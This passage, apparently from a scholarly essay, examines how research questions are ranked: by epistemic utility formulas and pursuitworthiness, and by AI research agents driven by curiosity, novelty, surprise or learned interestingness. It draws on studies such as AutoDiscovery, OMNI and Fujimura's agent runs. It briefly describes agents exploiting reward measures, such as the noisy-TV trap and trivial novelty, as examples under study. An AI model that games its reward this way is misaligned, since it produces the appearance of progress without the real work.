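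The coin toss also scores 0.25. To fix this, Pettigrew multiplies the error for each statement by a weight for its importance. He says he might prefer a slight improvement in his beliefs about the fundamental nature of reality to a great improvement in his beliefs about how many blades of grass are on his neighbour's lawn. A weight of nearly zero brings the coin toss's score down to nearly zero. But with weights, the second treatment scores higher than the first if its weight is more than 0.25 / 0.16 ≈ 1.56 times the first's.

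The ranking also depends on the choice of score. With a weight of 1.5 on the second question, that question scores higher than the first under Lindley's measure (1.08 to 1) but still lower under squared error (0.24 to 0.25). Both scores are strictly proper, so requiring a strictly proper score does not determine which one to use.

Isaac Levi, who had answered Rudner by separating belief from action, built a different theory of epistemic utility in his 1967 book *Gambling with Truth*. His inquirer wants to avoid error, but she also wants relief from agnosticism, so she values a precise true answer more than a vague one. In the simplest version, she lists n possible answers and rules out any whose probability is below q/n, where q is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for a bolder inquirer. With five answers, she rules out those below 20 per cent if q is 1, and those below 10 per cent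 if q is 0.5. Levi's utilities include no practical stakes, but they don't help her choose a question, because the list of answers comes from the problem she is already working on.

Ben Levinstein (2018), in *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory*, examines the weights by imagining that Wikipedia's editors reject Bob's carefully researched article on the history of his front lawn. They accept articles on quasars and medieval heresies, which are no more useful to most readers, so Levinstein concludes that some truths are more important than others for non-practical reasons.

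Fixed weights for importance cause no mathematical problems, but Levinstein objects that importance often depends on other facts. For example, Lyndon Johnson nearly lost his second campaign for the US Senate. If he had lost, he would never have been president, and five volumes about his life would not be worth reading.

Suppose a biographer wonders whether an obscure politician was ruthless as a student. The answer matters three times as much if he later had great influence, and ruthless students are more likely to end up with influence. She gives a probability of 0.4 to his having been both ruthless and influential, 0.4 to neither, and 0.1 to each of the other combinations, so she thinks it 50 per cent likely that he was ruthless. If a probability of x goes with a squared error that counts triple when he was influential, her expected penalty is

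(3 × 0.4 + 0.1)(1 − x)² + (3 × 0.1 + 0.4)x² = 1.3(1 − x)² + 0.7x²,

which is smallest when x is 0.65. By this score, she should expect to do better by believing something that her own evidence does not support. Levinstein proves that the problem is general. If a score adds up separate penalties for each belief, varies smoothly and always rewards getting closer to the truth, it cannot be proper and also let the importance of a statement depend on other facts.

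This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single score to measure everything good about a person's beliefs. It is less serious for a funder, who could fix the weights in advance, using her best estimate of how important each question will turn out to be, and score accuracy afterwards. Levinstein also allows that his proof might not apply to a score that does more than add up the penalties, though he knows of no satisfactory one.

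Another of his examples helps the defender of formulas. Dave wants to know about whatever problem most threatens humanity. In one possible world that is AI, in another it is global warming, and in a third it is famine. Dave's values are the same in all three, and only the facts determine whether he should read about machine learning, the carbon cycle or crop yields. So people who disagree about which research is important may disagree only about the facts, and further evidence could resolve their disagreement. But Dave could not have got his concern for humanity from that evidence.

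### Economic accounts of pursuitworthiness

Several philosophers have recently revived Peirce's approach to explain what makes an idea pursuitworthy, or deserving of further work. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, writes the pursuitworthiness of a project R as

PW(R) = EEG(R) − C(R),

where EEG is the expected epistemic gain and C the cost. He warns that the formula looks more precise than it is. To calculate a score, scientists would have to express gains and costs in the same unit, know every possible outcome and give each a probability. In foundational research they can seldom do any of this.

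Some comparisons need no exact scores. If two projects promise the same gain, scientists should choose the cheaper one, and if they cost the same, the one that promises more. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, give the example of the search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists argued that the search would be highly informative whether it found the particle or ruled it out. At the other extreme, testing the Standard Model at the energies where gravity matters would require a collider about a tenth as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

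Considering costs also improves on Laudan's advice to pursue whatever is solving problems fastest. Work on general relativity stagnated from about 1925 to 1955 and then flourished. Laudan's criterion would have counted against the theory during the stagnation, but Duerr and Fischer point out that a field can progress slowly just because few people work in it.

Duerr and Fischer then make the best available attempt to keep moral and political values out of the comparison. For them, the benefits of an idea are its prospects of having epistemic virtues such as explanatory power, accuracy and the ability to unify different phenomena. The costs are mainly mental effort, which is lower when an idea is simple or resembles something scientists already understand. (In *Pursuitworthy Experiments*, Fischer extends the approach to experiments, whose virtues include a clear signal and a simple design.)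 In their account, an impartial expert with only scientific aims should weigh the benefits against the costs.

An evaluator like this could rank two theories of gravity without asking how they would benefit anyone, much as Bridgman and Polanyi wanted, but she could not do it by formula. She has to decide how much explanatory power is worth a loss of simplicity. Duerr and Fischer tell her to adjust the weights she gives these qualities until they fit her general view of science and the achievements she most admires, such as Bohr's model of the atom. They say this takes judgment rather than calculation, and that two reasonable evaluators may disagree.

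They also present the account as an idealisation. Actual funders have other goals, and Fischer grants that epistemic and non-epistemic reasons for pursuing a project are hard to separate. A biologist may study cell division because it would answer many theoretical questions in cancer research, but people support cancer research mainly because they want to cure cancer.

### What the formulas settle

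All three calculations rank the first treatment higher if both questions have the same weight, but they differ in how much extra weight the second question needs to reverse that ranking.

| Measure | Question 1 | Question 2 | Weight at which question 2 overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical value of information | 3 | 2.4 | 1.25 |
| Expected information gain, in bits | 1 | 0.72 | 1.39 |
| Expected accuracy gain, squared error | 0.25 | 0.16 | 1.56 |

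People can agree on a choice without agreeing on exact weights. If one committee member thinks the second question deserves a weight of 1.6 and another thinks it deserves 3, they can agree to fund it, whichever measure they use. If everyone's weight is between 1 and 1.2, they can agree to fund the first. The committee can use the formulas to see which disagreements about values affect the decision.

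Costs need a similar judgment. If the first study costs $2 million and the second $1 million, the first offers 1.5 units of practical value per million and the second 2.4, so a committee that wants the most value from a fixed budget has a reason to start with the second. The committee can work this out without deciding what a unit of knowledge is worth in dollars, but whoever sets the budget has to decide that, because the money could go to hospitals instead. Pettigrew calls this setting an exchange rate between epistemic and practical utility. A committee needs another exchange rate if one of the studies would put patients at risk or make animals suffer.

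Given probabilities, utilities and costs, the formulas can rule out studies that could not change a decision, identify the better of two tests for the same question, and show when more precision is no longer worth its cost. The probabilities are ordinary scientific judgments, and defenders of the value-free ideal can treat them that way. The utilities and weights have to come from people's aims. A funder who leaves every weight at 1 is still making a choice that determines which group of patients will wait.

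The weights need not always be moral or political. Physicists who care only about understanding the universe could base the weights on that interest, and the formula would then rank their experiments without reference to human welfare. So the argument that scientists *must* use contextual values to choose questions is too strong for some pure research, although they still need some view of what is worth understanding. Contextual values are much harder to avoid in ranking the two treatments, because the order depends on how much one group's health should count against another's, and the health service could not learn that from a trial of either treatment.

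## Whether curiosity, novelty and interestingness are neutral goals for AI

A committee that ranks questions by formula has to choose weights that express what it wants. Some AI researchers have tried to avoid choosing weights by giving a system a general aim, such as curiosity or novelty, and letting it pick its own questions. Such an aim is not neutral, even though it mentions no industry, party or group of patients. Somebody has to define it precisely before a computer can pursue it, and every definition favours some questions over others.

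### Curiosity and the noise trap

Designers of a curious system usually give it a reward, a number that it learns to increase. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008) recalls that his first curious programs, from 1990, earned more reward the worse they predicted their next observation. He had assumed that a bad prediction meant there was something to learn.

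Random noise breaks this assumption. Suppose an agent can watch either of two lamps and must predict whether the lamp will be on. A coin toss controls the first lamp, so the best possible prediction is 50 per cent and the squared error is always 0.25. The second lamp follows a pattern, and as the agent learns it, the error falls from 0.25 to 0.16, 0.04 and finally 0. If the designer rewards error, the random lamp gives a reward of 0.25 every time while the patterned lamp's reward shrinks to 0, so the agent ends up watching the random lamp for ever. If the designer rewards the *fall* in error, as Schmidhuber did from 1991, the random lamp gives no reward and the patterned one gives 0.09, 0.12 and then 0.04.

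Researchers call the trap the noisy-TV problem. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated it in a simulated maze with a television that the agent could control, which let the agent keep rewarding itself without learning anything. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes the mistake as confusing ignorance, which more data could remove, with randomness, which it could not. Designers were still working on the problem in 2026, when *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang) proposed estimating how much error will remain after training and rewarding only the error above that level. On a small simulated grid that mixed learnable and random events, its agent built a more accurate model than agents that sought out raw error or places they had rarely visited.

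Schmidhuber's general version of the idea replaces prediction with compression. The agent stores everything it has observed and looks for a shorter way to encode it. Its reward is the number of bits it saves. Newton's law of gravity, for example, takes a few symbols to write down but shortens the record of every falling apple. On this account, a dark room and a screen of white noise are equally boring, because the agent soon has nothing left to compress in the room and can never compress the noise. The rule also gives no reward for the coin toss that scored a full bit of expected information gain, since seeing how one coin lands does not shorten the description of anything else.

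### What counts as progress

Compression progress is a serious candidate for a neutral aim. Schmidhuber argues that explaining the past better helps an agent predict the future, and so helps with whatever tasks people later give it. If he is right, people with opposed goals could all want a curious system.

Burda and colleagues give this some support. They trained agents on 48 Atari games with curiosity, rather than the game score, as the only reward. With one way of encoding the screen, the agents scored better than random play in 75 per cent of the games, but in a few games they did worse. The researchers suggest that curiosity often matched the score because game designers are good at building worlds that reward exploration. Nature isn't designed that way, although people do select and clean the datasets that research agents explore.

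The agent can only compress what somebody has recorded. Suppose a company holds a billion shopping transactions and a clinic holds records of 200 patients with a rare disease. A pattern that saves a hundredth of a bit per transaction saves ten million bits. A pattern that saves 100 bits per patient, perhaps by revealing the cause of the disease, saves 20,000. An agent with access to both datasets would favor the shopping pattern by 500 to 1. A designer could weight the two datasets equally instead, but would need a reason for doing so.

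What counts as noise also depends on the learner. The digits of π look random to a program that only counts how often each digit occurs, although a very short program can compute them. Schmidhuber accepts that different artificial observers will therefore find different science interesting. Bhaskara and Wang's estimate of the remaining error also includes whatever their particular model cannot learn. This uses limited capacity efficiently, as they say, but it would also steer the agent away from diseases that are hard to learn about and toward easier ones.

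Designers often simplify an agent's observations before the agent predicts them, so they must decide what to leave out. Burda and colleagues tested one encoding that keeps mainly the features the agent's actions can affect, and they warn that it may drop important things the agent cannot immediately affect. Lacey made a similar complaint about research strategies built around control, though this encoding was meant only to help a program learn.

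In his appendix, Schmidhuber openly assumes that compressing the history is good and sets aside the possibility that curiosity could do harm. An agent built to his plan would earn a reward for discovering how to make a virus more contagious. He does let designers combine the curiosity reward with an external one, for instance by adding them, so a designer could subtract points for danger. She would then have to decide how many bits of understanding justify a given risk.

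### Novelty and the choice of distance

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed a different aim with novelty search. The method rewards a candidate for being unlike those already tried, whether or not it brings the system closer to a goal. This can help when the direct route to a goal leads to a dead end. The designer needs a way to measure how different two candidates are. Two robots in a maze might count as different because they finish in different places, or because they took different routes to the same place.

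Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, list several measures already in use for the novelty of research questions. One is the number of bits a computer needs to encode an idea, given what its model already contains. Another is the idea's distance from known ideas, either in a network of concepts or in the internal space of a neural network. A third is whether anyone has linked two concepts before. Krenn and Champion say that each measure captures only a small aspect of scientific novelty.

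The choice of measure can decide which question comes first. Suppose a laboratory has studied whether two solvents, one with 6 carbon atoms per molecule and the other with 8, damage the liver in 40-year-olds. A research agent scores each of two further questions by its average distance from those two studies.

| Question | Distance in carbon atoms | Distance in years of age |
|---|---|---|
| Does a solvent with 16 carbon atoms damage the liver in 40-year-olds? | 9 | 0 |
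| Does a solvent with 7 carbon atoms damage the liver in 2-year-olds? | 1 | 38 |

The first question is more novel if the agent measures distance by chemistry, and the second is more novel if it measures distance by who is exposed. To add the two distances, the agent needs an exchange rate. If one carbon atom counts for as much as *w* years, the first question scores 9*w* and the second *w* + 38, so the first wins whenever *w* is above 4.75. A chemist might find a high rate natural and a paediatrician a low one, without either being mistaken about solvents. A question about whether poorer 40-year-olds suffer more from one of the original solvents would come last at any exchange rate. It would score only 1 in carbon atoms and 0 in years, because neither measure includes income.

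Instead of setting the rate by hand, a designer can use a text embedding, in which a neural network turns each question into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. But the network learned what is similar from the way people write. Two embeddings can also give different results, and then somebody has to choose between them.

Any fixed measure can also reward trivial variety. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), a later paper that Lehman and Stanley co-wrote, warns that an agent can exploit a measure of novelty by producing many trivial solutions that differ only on the surface. Krenn and Champion point out the opposite danger, that a tiny change to a system sometimes has severe consequences, which makes a small measured distance a poor reason to skip a question.

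### Surprise in AutoDiscovery

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, built at the research institute Ai2, that looks for surprising findings in a dataset without being given a research question. A language model proposes a hypothesis, and other copies of the model write and run code to test it. To measure surprise, the system asks the model many times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the results and then with them. It converts the share of "true" answers in each round into a probability distribution, and the score is how far the second distribution has moved from the first. A search algorithm then favors lines of inquiry that have produced surprises.

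The researchers ran it on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, allowing 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5 to 29 per cent more surprises than rival search methods. Of the findings that surprised the model, 67 per cent also surprised people with graduate degrees in science or engineering. That share was only 11, 15 and 21 per cent when the researchers instead rewarded findings that the model rated surprising, interesting or useful, respectively. This is good evidence that measuring a change in a model's beliefs works better than asking it whether it is surprised.

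The same people also rated how interesting the findings were, and here AutoDiscovery's own reward had no advantage. It averaged 0.73, while the other three averaged between 0.73 and 0.76. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interestingness is too subjective to guide a search. But their instructions already asked the model for a "creative and interesting" experiment, so the search for surprise started from a language model's sense of what is interesting. This may also explain the similar ratings, because if every version began with that request, changing the reward would make less difference.

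The score also depends on a threshold. A finding counts only if it moves the model's average belief from one side of a cut-off, usually 0.5, to the other. Suppose the designers ask ten times before the test and ten times after. If the model answers "true" 4 times and then 9 times, their formula gives average beliefs of

(1 + 4) / 12 ≈ 0.42 and (1 + 4 + 9) / 22 ≈ 0.64,

so the finding counts as a surprise. If it answers "true" 0 times and then 5 times, the averages are

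(1 + 0) / 12 ≈ 0.08 and (1 + 0 + 5) / 22 ≈ 0.27,

and the finding scores zero. Now let the hypothesis be that a pollutant is harmful, and recall the regulator who thinks a missed poison ten times as bad as a needless ban. She should restrict the pollutant at any probability above about 9 per cent. The second finding would change her decision. The first would not, because she would already have acted at 0.42. A cut-off of 0.5 suits someone who cares equally about both kinds of error.

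The surprise is also measured relative to the model. Agarwal and colleagues say they aim to expand the model's own knowledge, which they expect to approach the limits of human knowledge as models improve. Until then, something that every maize farmer knows but few people have written down could count as a discovery.

An AI system can also count a result as surprising when it has, in effect, already found it. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, noticed that AutoDiscovery compared each result with the model's original beliefs without taking earlier results into account. When they showed the model the most similar earlier findings before asking for its prior belief, the number of surprises fell by about 37 per cent. Experts who examined surprising hypotheses judged that earlier findings already bore on 13 of 44 in neuroscience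 and 8 of 32 in social science.

Correcting the reward alone barely changed the number of genuine surprises the search produced. For the search to work over a long run, the researchers had to discard hypotheses that earlier findings already made predictable and favour those that lay far from earlier ones in a text embedding. With both changes, the number of genuine surprises rose by about 31 per cent on average.

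According to Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026), cancer researchers who worked with AutoDiscovery found that some of its statistically surprising hypotheses made little biological or clinical sense until experts supplied the context. Bodhisattwa Prasad Majumder, one of AutoDiscovery's designers, calls the missing ability scientific taste and says that today's systems do not reliably have it. Ai2 wants researchers to bring their own priorities into the search, so it does not treat surprise as a complete aim.

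### Whose interest a model learns

If an agent lacks taste, its designer can try to copy it from people. Zhang and colleagues built OMNI, which uses a language model to predict which tasks humans would find interesting to learn next. They wanted to stop agents from wasting time on learnable but pointless tasks, such as endlessly rearranging silverware. Rewarding compression progress only partly prevents this, because the agent may still learn a little from each new arrangement.

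One experiment used a simplified version of the game Minecraft with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 that were far too hard. The agent practised tasks on which it was improving, but the program cut its chance of practising a boring task to a thousandth. The agent learned 82 of the 105 feasible tasks, compared with 55 when improvement alone guided it and 4 when it practised at random. Those 105 tasks included the boring ones, so the preference for interesting tasks increased the number of skills the agent acquired as well as changing which ones.

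But Zhang and colleagues had decided in advance which tasks were boring. They counted collecting one piece of wood as interesting and collecting two to ten pieces as boring repetition. The language model's judgments led to nearly the same results as these labels, which shows that its judgments about a game matched the researchers'. In science, repetition can be necessary. A second drug trial copies the first as closely as possible, and it may save patients from a false result.

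*OMNI-EPIC* (2024), which describes a successor to OMNI that invents its own tasks, traces the model's judgments of what is interesting to internet data. Those judgments therefore reflect what people have written about, and people with time, education and an audience write more than others. Residents who sample the air beside a refinery may care more about benzene than about any topic in physics, but they publish far less than physicists do. Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to go wrong once a system optimizes hard for it, and they suggest correcting it with further human ratings, which would require someone to choose the raters.

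For their SciMuse project, Xuemei Gu and Mario Krenn asked scientists how interesting they found research ideas generated by a language model. Khosrowi reports in *Automating Pursuitworthiness* that 110 research group leaders of the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation, rated 4,400 ideas. Nearly a quarter of the ideas scored 4 or 5 out of 5, including 394 (9 per cent) that scored 5. Gu and Krenn then trained two systems to predict the ratings of new ideas, and suggested that funding agencies might find such methods useful.

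The raters worked in many fields and were well qualified to recognise a stale idea, but they were all senior scientists at one well-funded institution. A system that predicted their ratings perfectly would identify the ideas that interest them, and a patients' group or a farmers' movement might have picked others from the same 4,400. The group leaders' interest is a respectable standard for choosing a collaboration between two of their own laboratories, but using it to allocate a national research budget would give them influence that nobody voted to give them.

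### The case for aims not tied to human tastes

Krenn, a physicist, and Heather Champion, a philosopher, want scientific aims that a computer can calculate and that apply to any scientist, human or machine. They argue that building an artificial scientist takes more than better engineering, because engineers first have to know what curiosity, understanding and the other traits of good researchers are. Philosophers can help by defining these traits by what a scientist can do, so that having them does not require human feelings.

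The main example comes from Krenn's own work. His programs kept designing quantum experiments that worked but took physicists weeks to understand. He found an answer in the work of the Dutch philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that a scientist understands a theory if she can recognise its characteristic consequences without calculating them exactly. Krenn's group used this idea to build Theseus, a program that represents experiments as simple graphs. Physicists could see at once why its solutions worked and could extend them to new cases.

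Krenn and Champion also cite Chef Watson, an IBM project that treated creativity as novelty combined with usefulness. It scored a new dish by how much it would change a statistical model of existing recipes and how pleasant its flavours were likely to be. Professional chefs judged many of the results both new and good. Krenn and Champion see this as a reason to look for similar scores that computers could optimise in science.

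Human taste may also leave good ideas unexplored. One of Krenn's programs found more than a dozen gravitational-wave detector designs that are, in theory, more sensitive than the ones hundreds of physicists had developed over decades. After half a year of analysis, his team still did not understand the principle behind the new designs. A system that pursued only ideas physicists found comprehensible and appealing might have missed them.

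The examples are better evidence that these aims can be computed than that they are independent of human taste. Chef Watson's designers based their measure of pleasantness on human ratings. Krenn's detector program searched for greater sensitivity because physicists want to detect gravitational waves. De Regt's definition of understanding applies to machines as well as people, but it covers only when a scientist has understood something, not what she should try to understand.

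Krenn and Champion admit that even with more than 4,000 rated ideas, they cannot yet explain what makes an idea interesting. They expect humans to keep setting the broad directions of research and allocating resources, guided partly by ethics and society's needs. Computable aims would then guide the search within a direction people had chosen.

### Political neutrality and contestable standards

An aim can favour no political view and still rank questions by a standard that people have good reason to dispute. A laboratory that chose its questions in alphabetical order would not be siding with manufacturers or residents, but nobody would think it had chosen the questions most worth asking. Compression progress is a far better standard than alphabetical order because many scientists value simple explanations of large amounts of data. But a doctor who wants to help the sickest patients or a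 farmer who wants to keep caterpillars off her maize may still reject it, even if they share the politics of a physicist who accepts it.

Because these aims rest on epistemic values, a system that pursues them can keep moral and political values out of the agenda within pure physics, as the ranking formulas can. It can't do so when a funder uses it to divide money between physics and medicine. A funder who ranks both by bits saved has decided that relief from illness matters only as a source of data, and that decision doesn't follow from valuing simple explanations.

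Khosrowi calls even the choice between epistemic aims "value-laden". A system built to find surprises may propose work that fits no existing theory and attracts little funding, while one built to forecast citations may miss the surprises. He also objects to inferring that scientists should pursue a discovery from the fact that they would not otherwise make it. Similarly, a result can be surprising without being worth having. He wants an independent standard for which questions deserve work, and agreement in the scientific community that the system's target tracks it.

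That standard may be too strict, since nobody applies it to human curiosity. Universities let mathematicians follow their interests, and society has benefited. A funder could defend a curious AI system in the same way, as one part of a varied programme whose results people judge afterwards. But mathematicians are curious about different things, so a question that bores one may attract another, whereas copies of a single AI system share one definition of what is new. If that definition measures distance in carbon atoms, every copy will rank the question about the 2-year-olds last.

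## What AI systems study when the question is left to them

A designer can tell a language model to find a question worth studying instead of defining novelty or surprise herself. Her values may still affect the agenda, even though she writes no formula and sets no weights, because her instructions guide the model. The data it can reach and the texts it learned from also guide its choice. Few researchers have examined what such systems choose, and the most direct evidence comes from one small study.

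### Setting the area and forming the question

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) separates three decisions in automated research: setting the area, forming and selecting a specific question, and selecting which outputs to report. In the best-known demonstrations, people set the area and selected the outputs. The AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers, worked in a subfield its user specified, and the developers of its successor submitted the output they found most promising. Fujimura described only a broad area in one or two sentences, let the system form and select the question, and reported every run.

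The research agent was an ordinary coding agent with a long set of instructions. In the final version, it wrote down the first three questions it came up with. It then listed at least six recent technologies, worked out what each had made possible, and looked for people outside computer science who could use it to make a judgment they could not make before. From these it wrote at least twelve more questions. It discarded those that failed certain checks, had a second AI model criticise the best five, and chose the question with the highest total score for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability.

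Fujimura wrote that scoring rule, which weights the five qualities equally. As with the ranking formulas, different weights could have changed the winners, so a person had decided how much impact should count relative to novelty before the agent wrote any questions.

### Thirteen development runs

Fujimura developed the system over 13 runs, revising its Japanese instructions along the way. In the first run, the agent had no assigned field and no procedure for choosing a question. It listed two candidates and picked an exact calculation in a version of the birthday problem (the chance that two people in a group share a birthday). It was allowed three hours and finished in about 12 minutes.

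For the next nine runs, Fujimura set the field as computer science. For the eleventh, Fujimura set no field and added a sentence inviting the agent to devise research on themes such as using open data to discover societal problems, or proposing tools to help solve them. The table shows the totals from Fujimura's classification of the candidate questions, including those from the five later runs that tested the finished system.

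| What the agent was told about the area | Runs | Candidate questions | Concerned with societal problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Computer science | 9 | 121 | 6 |
| Any field, with a hint toward societal problems | 3 | 47 | 44 |
| The same hint, in English (finished system) | 5 | 77 | 77 |

In the first run with the hint, 14 of the model's 15 candidates concerned societal problems, compared with none in its previous two runs. It chose to study the monitoring of PFAS in drinking water. Its previous choice was to study how computers reuse stored results.

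An agent told to work on computer science will write about computers, so changes to the instructions that name no topic are more revealing. When Fujimura told the agent to write for future autonomous research agents, 16 of 19 candidates from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and then 15 of 18, were about the behaviour of AI models or research practice. For the same readers, only 4 of 15 candidates from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol were about those subjects. When Fujimura changed the readers to researchers and practitioners in the field, none of GPT-6.1 Sol's candidates were about those subjects and 11 were about computer systems.

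The agent also seems to have picked up topics that nobody meant to suggest. Its instructions limited its storage and computing time, and in the tenth run 7 of its 15 candidates were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data. Fujimura thinks it drew topics from its own working conditions, and the next version of the instructions told it not to.

The choice of model could also affect which country's problems are studied. In the thirteenth run, Opus 5.5 based 14 of its 15 candidates on Japanese institutions and data, and chose to study machine translation of Japan's new names for weather warnings. GPT-6.1 Sol also received instructions in Japanese and the hint toward societal problems, but used no Japanese institutions or data. The language of the instructions therefore cannot explain the difference by itself, though it may have influenced Opus. If this pattern held more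 widely, a funding agency that switched models to save money could move its research from one country's problems to another's without anyone deciding to.

These runs were not a controlled experiment, so they cannot show which sentence caused the shift toward societal problems. Fujimura often changed the model, its environment and other instructions at the same time. The version that introduced the hint also told the agent to write for people who work on the problem, and Fujimura never tried removing the field without adding the hint. The 15 candidates from one run are also not independent observations, because one agent wrote them together. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because the shift lasted through every later run. To identify the cause, someone would have to run one model many times with and without a single sentence.

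### Five runs and 77 questions

Fujimura then translated the instructions into English, ran a pilot and froze the system. The study reports the pilot and four preplanned runs, all with GPT-6.1 Sol. Nobody gave the agent research advice after it started. It wrote 77 candidate questions, including 17 about the environment, 14 about disasters and water, 12 about food and agriculture, 7 about health and 3 about cultural heritage. None was about AI or research practice. The instructions pointed toward societal problems, so this result shows that the agent followed the hint, but it is weak evidence of what the agent would choose without one.

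The agent could choose any question within that area, but it kept returning to similar topics and data. In all five runs, its first question was about heat. In four of them, it chose a study that used annual satellite embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a year's satellite images. The last two studies both used the US National Wetlands Inventory. One was about how to choose training points so that a map would pick up small wetlands, and the other was about whether the embeddings help to match wetlands with similar water conditions.

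Fujimura attributes this convergence partly to the rules, which required the agent to use a recent technology with public outputs and check its answer against public records. Few resources meet both conditions. In the last run, the second-highest-scoring question was whether software that separates sounds preserves faint bird calls, but the agent dropped it because it could not access the software. Much undone science would also be ruled out, because nobody has yet collected the data. The Louisiana residents could not have got such an agent to study short peaks of benzene unless someone had already published the measurements.

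Two other AI models reviewed the five finished papers. They rated the questions 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5 on average, gave low marks for novelty and generality, and in 19 of 20 reviews judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. Fujimura considers the system weakest at choosing questions whose answers matter and are not fixed by the design. But only AI models reviewed the papers, and a model from the same family as one of these systems may share its blind spots. Fujimura also saw three later results before deciding to count the pilot. Because one model carried out all five studies, its habits may explain the wetlands as well as the rules do.

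Fujimura concludes that when the question is left to AI, a human still chooses the area, but that choice becomes "small, explicit and testable". It is explicit and testable, since anyone can read the sentence and try another, but it is small only in the number of words. Fujimura had also made other choices by writing the scoring rule, the checks and a list of types of study to avoid.

### The pull toward available data

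Scientists who use AI while choosing their own questions may also drift toward subjects with plenty of data. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

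Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers than those who did not and received 4.84 times more citations. They also became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. As a group, however, their papers covered less ground. To measure this, the researchers used a text embedding to give each paper a position in a space of 768 dimensions. They then drew batches of papers and calculated each batch's "knowledge extent", the distance from its average position to the paper farthest away:

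KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖,

where pᵢ is the position of a paper and c is the average position. The median extent was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers. A single unusual paper can determine the extent of a batch, but a second measure, based on how evenly papers spread across topics, also showed AI papers to be more concentrated. Papers that cited the same AI paper also engaged with one another 22 per cent less than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

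Hao and colleagues describe this as AI adoption shrinking the range of topics that scientists study. But their figure of 4.63 per cent compares AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it. With only 0.75 per cent of papers using AI, science as a whole could still cover as wide a range of topics as before. Almost any method suits some subjects better than others. Papers that rely on telescopes presumably cover fewer subjects than other papers do, but that would not show that telescopes had narrowed science.

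Science would narrow if researchers abandoned other subjects in order to use AI. Scientists who use AI publish more papers and receive more citations, which would give others a motive to switch, but this too is only a correlation. Productive, well-funded scientists may be the first to adopt new tools. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage for AI users when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. They acknowledge that they could not fully establish cause and effect.

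They also looked for the reason AI papers cluster. How much scientists used AI on a topic was related to the availability of data, but had almost no relation to the topic's popularity, its earlier impact or how highly funders ranked it. This agrees with Fujimura's runs, although most of the 41.3 million papers predate large language models and people chose their questions. The finding is about what AI tools make attractive to human scientists, and an AI system choosing for itself might behave differently.

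In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use the McNamara fallacy to explain why research projects that use AI favor problems that are easy to measure. People who commit this fallacy measure what is easy to measure, disregard the rest, presume it is unimportant, and end up denying that it exists. Engineers need numerical scores to train and evaluate an AI system, and usually a lot of data in a convenient format, so these projects tend toward problems that supply both.

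Bisht and colleagues' main example is the search for a solid electrolyte, the material that charged particles would move through in a new kind of battery. A program called MatterGen can propose materials with whatever property its users specify, but someone still has to decide whether the most urgent problem is how well the material conducts, how stable it is where it touches other parts, or whether a factory could produce it in volume. Researchers who pursue conductivity because their software handles it well are choosing a problem to suit their tool. Bisht and colleagues call this technology push. The alternative is to identify what is holding battery science back first, and then look for a suitable tool.

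They cite Hao and colleagues as evidence that science is narrowing, so the two papers are not independent evidence of it. They also ran an experiment in which 12 leading models from four providers proposed similar hypotheses in two areas of natural science. They suspect that training models on human ratings contributes to this similarity, because raters prefer familiar answers. A laboratory that bought models from several companies to get a variety of questions might then get less variety than it expected.

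Data exist because somebody thought a subject worth recording and found the money to record it. An agent can study American wetlands with public data, for example, because the United States made an inventory of them. An agent that goes wherever the records are best therefore follows the priorities of the people who paid for those records and neglects the subjects they neglected, even though a preference for data is not in itself moral or political. A funder who wants an agent to study something else may first have to pay people to collect data on it.

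### Who chose the mathematics problems

Bisht and colleagues treat mathematics as a partial exception, because a computer can check a proof in seconds without an experiment. An AI system working on mathematics does not depend on existing measurements, although it may still depend on the questions people have asked.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 per cent of these problems and special cases of another 27 per cent. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). The model found the proofs largely on its own, but it did not choose the problems. OpenAI gave it about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated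 math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it made progress on roughly 9 per cent of them.

Leech and colleagues describe the 4,000 as major open problems. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, did not explain who had picked them or by what standard, though it directed readers to an online repository for further details of how the company obtained the results. OpenAI had said more about a smaller release in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, where it described the problems as being of substantial interest to the mathematicians who work on them. By that standard, the model was working on what specialists found interesting, as the systems trained on SciMuse's ratings were meant to do.

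People chose which 4,000 problems to pose, and the model's abilities determined which 372 of them now have new results. If its successes cluster in certain branches of mathematics, those branches will advance faster, whether or not anyone considered them the most important. Mathematicians may then pose more problems of the kind it can solve.

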